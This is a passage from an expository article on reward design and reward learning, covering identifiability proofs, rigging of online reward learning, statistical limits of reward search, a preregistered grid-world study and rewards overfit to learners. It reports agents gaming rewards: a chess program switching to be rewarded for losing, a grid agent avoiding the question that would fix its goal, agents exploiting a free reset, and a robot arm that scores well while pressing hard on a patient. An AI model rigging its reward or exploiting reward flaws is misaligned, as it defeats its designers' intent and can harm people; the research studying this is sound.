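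Another of their theorems covers small errors in the observed behaviour. Suppose a person with β = 1 values the left option 0.001 more than the right one and so chooses it 50.025 percent of the time. If they valued it 0.001 less, they would choose it 49.975 percent of the time. An error of 0.05 percentage points in the observed frequency is therefore enough to reverse the inferred preference. This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the distance used in the theorem ignores the size of a preference. It counts this reversal as the largest possible error, although the person would hardly care which option they got.

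These theorems allow any reward. Excluding extreme potentials would rule out the lava example, but Skalse and Abate point out that a restricted set must still contain the true reward. Villin and colleagues restrict the set to weighted sums of known features, with a limit on the weights. They measure error by the reward the agent loses and find that a somewhat suboptimal expert adds error only in proportion to how suboptimal it is.

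The agent could also try to learn the model of the person. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) discusses a result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that an agent can't learn both the reward and the model from the same behaviour if all it has to go on is a preference for simple explanations. For example, the same chess moves fit a good player who wants to win and a terrible player who wants to lose. A designer can avoid this problem by training on cases where the reward is known, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) does. That method's guarantee still assumes that the right answer is among the candidates, but the candidates are now possible links between behaviour and reward.

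Even perfect behaviour may not reveal which candidate reward is true. In an example from *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025), only the answer 0 is correct under one candidate, while both 0 and 1 are correct under the other. If the first is true, an expert always answers 0, but a learner that considers every policy that is optimal under either candidate can't rule out one that answers 0 to all the questions seen so far and 1 to the rest. Assuming that experts pick at random among correct answers rules that policy out, but the assumption may be wrong. If both answers were correct and the expert preferred 0, ten answers of 0 would lead the learner to favour the wrong candidate by 1,024 to 1.

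People may also still be learning what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove that if a person's average regret falls to zero, an observer can do nearly as well as the person by copying their latest choice. But no method can recover the full reward of every such person. For example, someone who settles on thrillers may never reveal whether they prefer comedies to westerns.

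A person whose choices stay noisy in a known way reveals more about their reward. If someone with β = 1 eventually chooses thrillers 60 percent of the time, comedies 30 percent and westerns 10 percent, then the reward for thrillers is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 higher than for comedies, and the reward for comedies is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 higher than for westerns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that average choice frequencies recover the reward in this case, up to an additive constant, if the person's own estimates improve fast enough.

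### Agents that steer what they learn

An agent that tries to maximise its reward while it is still learning what that reward is may have an incentive to influence the lesson. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two properties that limit this. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment alone determine the reward, and the agent's actions only help to reveal those facts:

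P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

Here h is the agent's complete history and μ is a possible environment. A process is *unriggable* if the average reward function the agent expects to learn does not depend on its policy.

In one example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its goal. The banker's reward is 10 and the doctor's is 1, so a child that maximises reward would prefer the answer "banker".

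| What the child believes about the parents | Learning process |
|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answers independently, and either answer is equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

In the middle row, the child can't make "banker" more likely by choosing whom to ask. But if the parents disagree, whom the child asks still determines its goal.

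Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove a partial converse, that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every complete history. The two processes therefore have the same optimal behaviour, though the second may have a larger set of environments. The rewards in the second process can be odd. For the middle row, if both parents would say "banker", the equivalent reward is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

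An unriggable process can therefore still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program will be rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can press a switch so that it will be rewarded for losing instead. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half whether or not it presses the switch, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is easier than winning, so the program presses the switch.

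Riggable learning processes allow worse outcomes. Armstrong and colleagues trained a Q-learning agent in a small grid where each move cost 0.1, with money on one side of the agent and a stethoscope on the other. The agent could ask its parents which career to pursue, and both would say "doctor". Until it asked, the process gave the two careers equal weight, so taking the money was worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. After asking, only the doctor's reward would have counted, and the agent could have earned less than 1 from it. The agent learned to take the money without asking, which earned −0.1 by the doctor's reward, even though this correct reward was one of its two candidates and asking would have identified it.

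Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to define the goal by what the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy. In the grid, the default was to walk to the mother, so the correct reward was whatever she would say if asked. Avoiding her no longer changed the goal, and the agent went straight to the stethoscope and earned 0.9. This method requires a good estimate of what would have happened under the default policy and precise definitions of things like "asking" and "parent". They also note that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so a designer who wants to rule out rigging has to settle much of the process in advance.

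## What do empirical tests add to the proofs?

If the set of candidates includes R_O, the best candidate does at least as well as R_O by definition, so no experiment is needed to show it. If an experiment seems to contradict this, either it compared R_O with something other than the best candidate or its scores are wrong.

One well-measured example is enough to show that, for a given agent and environment, some reward does strictly better than the confounded reward. Sorg and colleagues had such an example in the bird that could not see distant worms. Its gain from the searched reward was more than 300 times the margin of error. That result doesn't show how large the gain is for other agents, how often designers find a better reward, or whether the same reward works elsewhere. Only measurement can answer those questions, because the answers depend on the agents and problems that people build.

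*Causal Reward World Models* (2026), which proposes a competing method, examined how often searched rewards fail, using those that Eureka and URDP generated for 20 robot manipulation tasks. It reported that 21.2 percent of Eureka's rewards gave the agent no useful learning signal, and 10.4 percent let it earn a high reward while failing the task. For URDP, the figures were 12.6 and 4.7 percent.

Designers need to test a reward even when they can compare it with a known good one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured the distance between the rewards found by four search methods and the rewards supplied with each task, ignoring differences due to potential-based shaping. The correlation between this distance and the trained agent's score was −0.08 on one group of tasks and +0.08 on another.

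### How many runs does a search need?

U(R) is an average over everything that could happen, but a designer sees only a sample of runs. Suppose the designer tries K candidates with m independent runs each, and that every run's return lies between 0 and 1. Write Û(R) for the average return in the sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, limits the chance of a large error:

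Pr(|Û(R) − U(R)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²)

The chance that at least one of the K estimates is off by this much is at most K times as large. Setting 2Ke^(−2mε²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives:

ε = √(ln(2K/δ) / (2m))

With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate is therefore within ε of the truth. Let R̂ be the candidate with the highest estimate. Then:

U(R̂) ≥ Û(R̂) − ε ≥ Û(R*) − ε ≥ U(R*) − 2ε

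The first and last steps follow from the accuracy of the estimates, and the middle step holds because R̂ has the highest estimated score. So when scores are estimates, the basic guarantee is that if R_O is in the set, the selected reward R̂ is at most 2ε worse than R_O.

For 120 candidates and δ = 0.05, ln(2K/δ) is about 8.48. An ε of 0.05 takes about 1,700 runs per candidate, or more than 200,000 in total, and the selected reward could still be 0.10 below the best. The number of runs per candidate grows slowly as candidates are added, so 1,200 candidates would need about 2,200 runs each. Halving ε takes four times as many runs.

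Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which every run scores either 0 or 1. Real learners are often more consistent. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.06, the average of 20 runs is usually within 0.03 of the true mean.

### Why the winner's score is too high

A search picks the candidate with the highest estimated return, and a high estimate is partly luck. Suppose 120 candidates all have a true return of 0.50, each gets three runs, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. The estimates have a standard deviation of 0.2/√3, or about 0.115. The highest of 120 such estimates is on average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears to score about 0.80. If R_O has a true return of 0.60, the designer will probably replace it with a worse reward and report a gain of about 0.20.

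As a safeguard, the designer can rerun the winner and R_O with fresh random seeds and ignore the search scores. This leaves only two estimates, so K = 2, and reaching an ε of 0.05 takes about 880 runs of each reward. If the winner's new average is more than 2ε above R_O's, the designer can be confident that the winner is better.

A retest can't recover a good candidate that the search dropped through bad luck, so a designer may prefer to retest several finalists. But if the designer then picks the finalist with the best retest score, that score is also likely to be too high because it was used for selection, and an unbiased estimate needs a third set of runs.

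### A search with its tests fixed in advance

Metoyer used all three sets of runs in a November 2026 study. Before the search began, Metoyer posted the full plan, including the code, the rule for choosing a winner and every final comparison, in a public, time-stamped repository. This practice, called preregistration, stops a researcher from choosing the comparisons after seeing the results.

The agent moves through small grid rooms with keys, doors and boxes. It learns with PPO, a common policy-gradient method. R_O is the task reward, which pays for success and pays more for finishing sooner. Each candidate adds four drives to it: to see a new view, to pick something up, to drop something, and to open or close something. Each drive has a need h, which lies between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.5. The total drive is:

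V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

At each step, the agent receives a reward equal to the drop in V. Each of the four needs has a weight w, a relief (how far one event lowers it) and a refill rate, so twelve numbers define a candidate. Setting all the weights to zero leaves only the task reward, so the set of candidates contains R_O.

Metoyer ran two searches of 120 candidates each. One drew candidates at random. The other used CMA-ES, which began by sampling around zero weights and shifted its sampling each generation toward candidates that had scored well. Every candidate got three runs on each of two training tasks, making 1,440 runs in all. A run's score was its success rate averaged over all of training, so faster learners scored higher.

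With six runs per candidate, the formula gives an ε of 0.84, so the search scores carried no guarantee. Metoyer therefore retested the top three candidates from each search with ten new runs per task. This added 120 runs and brought the total to 1,560.

| Finalist | Search score | Retest score |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, first | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES, second | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES, third | 0.676 | 0.497 |
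| Random search, first | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random search, second | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random search, third | 0.510 | 0.619 |

During the search, every CMA-ES finalist scored above every random one, but the order reversed in the retest. Selection by luck would explain why the CMA-ES scores fell, but not why the random finalists' scores rose. Metoyer suggests that the retest's different random seeds may have contributed, but did not test either explanation.

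The finalist with the best retest score from each search went on to the final evaluation, with 20 fresh runs per task. The tasks included KeyCorridor, which neither search had used. In KeyCorridor, the agent must find a key behind one door and use it to open another.

| Reward | DoorKey (training task) | UnlockPickup (training task) | KeyCorridor (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone (R_O) | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
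| R_O plus a novelty bonus | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Random-search winner | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| CMA-ES winner | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Hand-designed drives | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

On the held-out task, all 20 runs with the CMA-ES winner scored higher than all 20 runs with R_O. If the choice of reward made no difference, this result would occur about once in 138 billion tries. That settles the existence claim for this learner on this task, although certifying it with Hoeffding's inequality would have required a gap of 0.66 with so few runs. The comparison tests weak mitigation, because the scores don't account for the search.

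On the held-out task, KeyCorridor, the hand-designed drives solved the task reliably in all 20 runs, compared with 4 for the CMA-ES winner. But for that task Metoyer had limited the events that counted to picking up a key and opening the locked door. On UnlockPickup, where the drives responded to any pickup and any door, they did worse than both searched rewards. Metoyer suggests that the CMA-ES winner struggled in KeyCorridor because it rewards only the first door the agent opens, which may be the wrong one. The hand-designed drive for opening doors also refills, so the experiment can't separate the effect of refilling from the effect of limiting which events count.

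Metoyer predicted that the CMA-ES winner would beat the random-search winner on both training tasks, but neither test found a reliable difference. One possible reason is that only a few choices mattered. If a good reward needs positive weights on picking up and opening, and no refill for either, one random draw in 16 meets all four conditions. A search of 120 draws would contain seven or eight such rewards. The CMA-ES winner beat the random-search winner on the held-out task, but one winner from each search is too few to rank the search methods.

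### An exploit the search never saw

Metoyer then turned an action that had no effect into a free reset, which sets every need to zero and gives the agent the whole remaining drive as reward. The CMA-ES winner has four positive weights, so a reset at the start of an episode gives a reward of 0.64. Metoyer therefore predicted before the test that learning would collapse. New agents trained on DoorKey with the CMA-ES winner scored 0.829 without the reset and 0.136 with it. The second score is well below the 0.286 for agents trained on the task reward alone, although those runs used different seeds.

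The basic theorem compares candidates within a single environment, and adding the reset created a new one. Because R_O is in the candidate set, the theorem guarantees only that the best candidate in the new environment does at least as well as R_O there. It puts no lower limit on the new score of the CMA-ES winner, which was chosen for the old environment, so that reward can score below R_O without contradicting the theorem. R_O should still score about 0.286 in the new environment, since the reset gives the agent no reward when the weights are zero. A designer who repeated the search with the reset in place, and scored R_O as well, could have kept R_O or found something better.

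*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), an earlier study of hand-designed drives, found that a reset the agent could press cut the number of DoorKey runs that learned the task from 71 of 80 to 2 of 80. This was a failure of learning, since the reward still favoured solving the task. The drives could provide a reward of at most 0.75 per episode, and on each of 200 sampled layouts some route to the goal yielded more than that in total. An optimal agent would press the reset once or twice and then solve the task.

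Under the searched reward, an agent that never solves the task earns at most 0.64 per episode, while one that presses the reset and then reaches the goal in 26 steps earns about 1.6. Twenty-six steps is the longest of the shortest routes in the earlier study's sample. PPO did not find this behaviour in most runs. Late in training, its agents pressed the reset on 7.9 percent of steps, less than the one in seven expected from random choice, and their other choices were still close to random. An exact planner would have handled the new action easily, so the designer has to test a reward with the learner that will use it.

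In the earlier study, a penalty of 0.1 per press restored success in all 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.01 restored it in only 3. Metoyer had predicted that agents would keep pressing under the larger penalty. This was one of 9 hypotheses, out of 23, that the results did not support.

A search can reject a reward for a failure only if that failure can occur in its trial runs. Metoyer therefore recommends adding foreseeable exploits, such as a reset, to the worlds used for the search. It can be hard to guess which worlds will be informative. In simulated driving, *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) found that looking for worlds that would expose a reward's faults led to better rewards than choosing worlds at random or choosing the hardest ones. One useful world looked easy because the road was nearly empty, with only two other vehicles, but the reward made the car crash there.

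### Rewards tuned to one learner

The learner may change as well as the world. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards on the same hungry and thirsty animal. They ranked the rewards by how many steps the animal spent not hungry, then changed a setting of the Q-learning agent and ranked them again.

They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of rewards keeps its order, −1 if every pair switches, and 0 if half switch. When the discount factor changed from 0.99 to 0.8, τ was only 0.07, so about 54 percent of pairs kept their order. Between two learning rates, τ was 0.11.

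Noise probably accounts for some of this disagreement, since each score was an average of ten runs. Booth and colleagues therefore repeated the most extreme cases 1,000 times. One reward gave 0.1 when the animal was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. With this reward, the animal was free of hunger for about 94,000 of its 400,000 training steps when the discount factor was 0.8, but for only about 13,000 when it was 0.99.

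Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect. For 107 human-written rewards, the correlations between pairs of four algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Still, R_O was the best reward for both PPO and a related method, A2C, which is a reason to keep R_O available if the learner is likely to change.

Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit if another reward does worse with the learners used for tuning but better across the wider range of learners that matter. A reward chosen for a single agent is especially likely to be overfit, but this does no harm as long as the agent stays the same.

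People also overfit rewards. Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to design a reward for the animal. They checked 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easier layouts. Of these, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one algorithm, one person's final choice scored 1,031, while a reward they had discarded scored 138,092. The test is fairly easy to fail because a discarded reward has to do better with only one of the three algorithms, but a gap that large is hard to dismiss.

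More recent work has found the same dependence in language models. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, and the reward model that produced the best results differed between language models. The length of training also mattered. A substitute reward can have an advantage over the true one, but this advantage appeared in the first few passes through the data and could later disappear.

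Even random rewards can appear useful, depending on the model being trained. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics, by 21.4 percentage points on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems.

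Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that Qwen had already seen the MATH-500 benchmark. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1-8B. Another is that clipping, a step in the training algorithm, amplifies behaviors the model already has. A third is that stronger models gain more in general. Whichever is right, a designer who tested only Qwen on MATH-500 would have credited the reward with gains that came from the model.

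The same model can also respond differently at different stages of training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints (saved versions) of one model on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later, more accurate checkpoint gained more on average.

Some learned rewards carry over to new learners. *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) trained reward networks using one algorithm and gave them to agents that used another, such as PPO instead of TD3. The new agents learned efficiently, and the networks showed no sign of overfitting to the first learner's settings. Zheng and colleagues' lifetime rewards also helped agents that used a different learning method. Neither result shows which rewards will transfer, so a designer who plans to change the learner has to test the reward with the new one.

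### What a good test reports

Suppose a designer reports that a searched reward scored 0.80 and R_O scored 0.60. As the example with 120 equal candidates showed, such a gap can come from luck alone. To judge it, a reader needs to know how many candidates the designer tried, how many runs each one got, how both rewards scored on fresh runs, and how much those scores varied between runs. The designer should also state whether R_O was a candidate, and how much compute went into the search and into tuning the agent that used R_O.

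Fresh runs of the same task rule out luck but don't test whether a reward transfers to other tasks and learners. To test that, the designer has to keep at least one task and one learner out of the search. Metoyer held out a task but used only PPO, so the results don't show whether the winning reward would work with another learner.

Search methods also need to be tested on held-out tasks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 features of such methods on nine tasks, and only four features clearly helped. The researchers then built two new methods after trying 24 configurations on four tasks. The new methods ranked first and second across 21 tasks, but tuning on those four tasks could have produced that result. They still ranked first and second when the researchers excluded the four tasks, and also when the researchers excluded all seven tasks used in development.

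A good report also describes what the agent does, since more runs only measure its score more precisely. Two of the same researchers rated video clips of the trained agents. In simulated walking and crawling tasks, the agent earned more than 75 percent of the reward needed to count as a success in 9 of 67 clips, and the raters judged its movement unnatural in all nine. The researchers also wrote two simple control programs that earned comparable rewards by hopping backwards or rocking in place. In another task, a robot arm scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.
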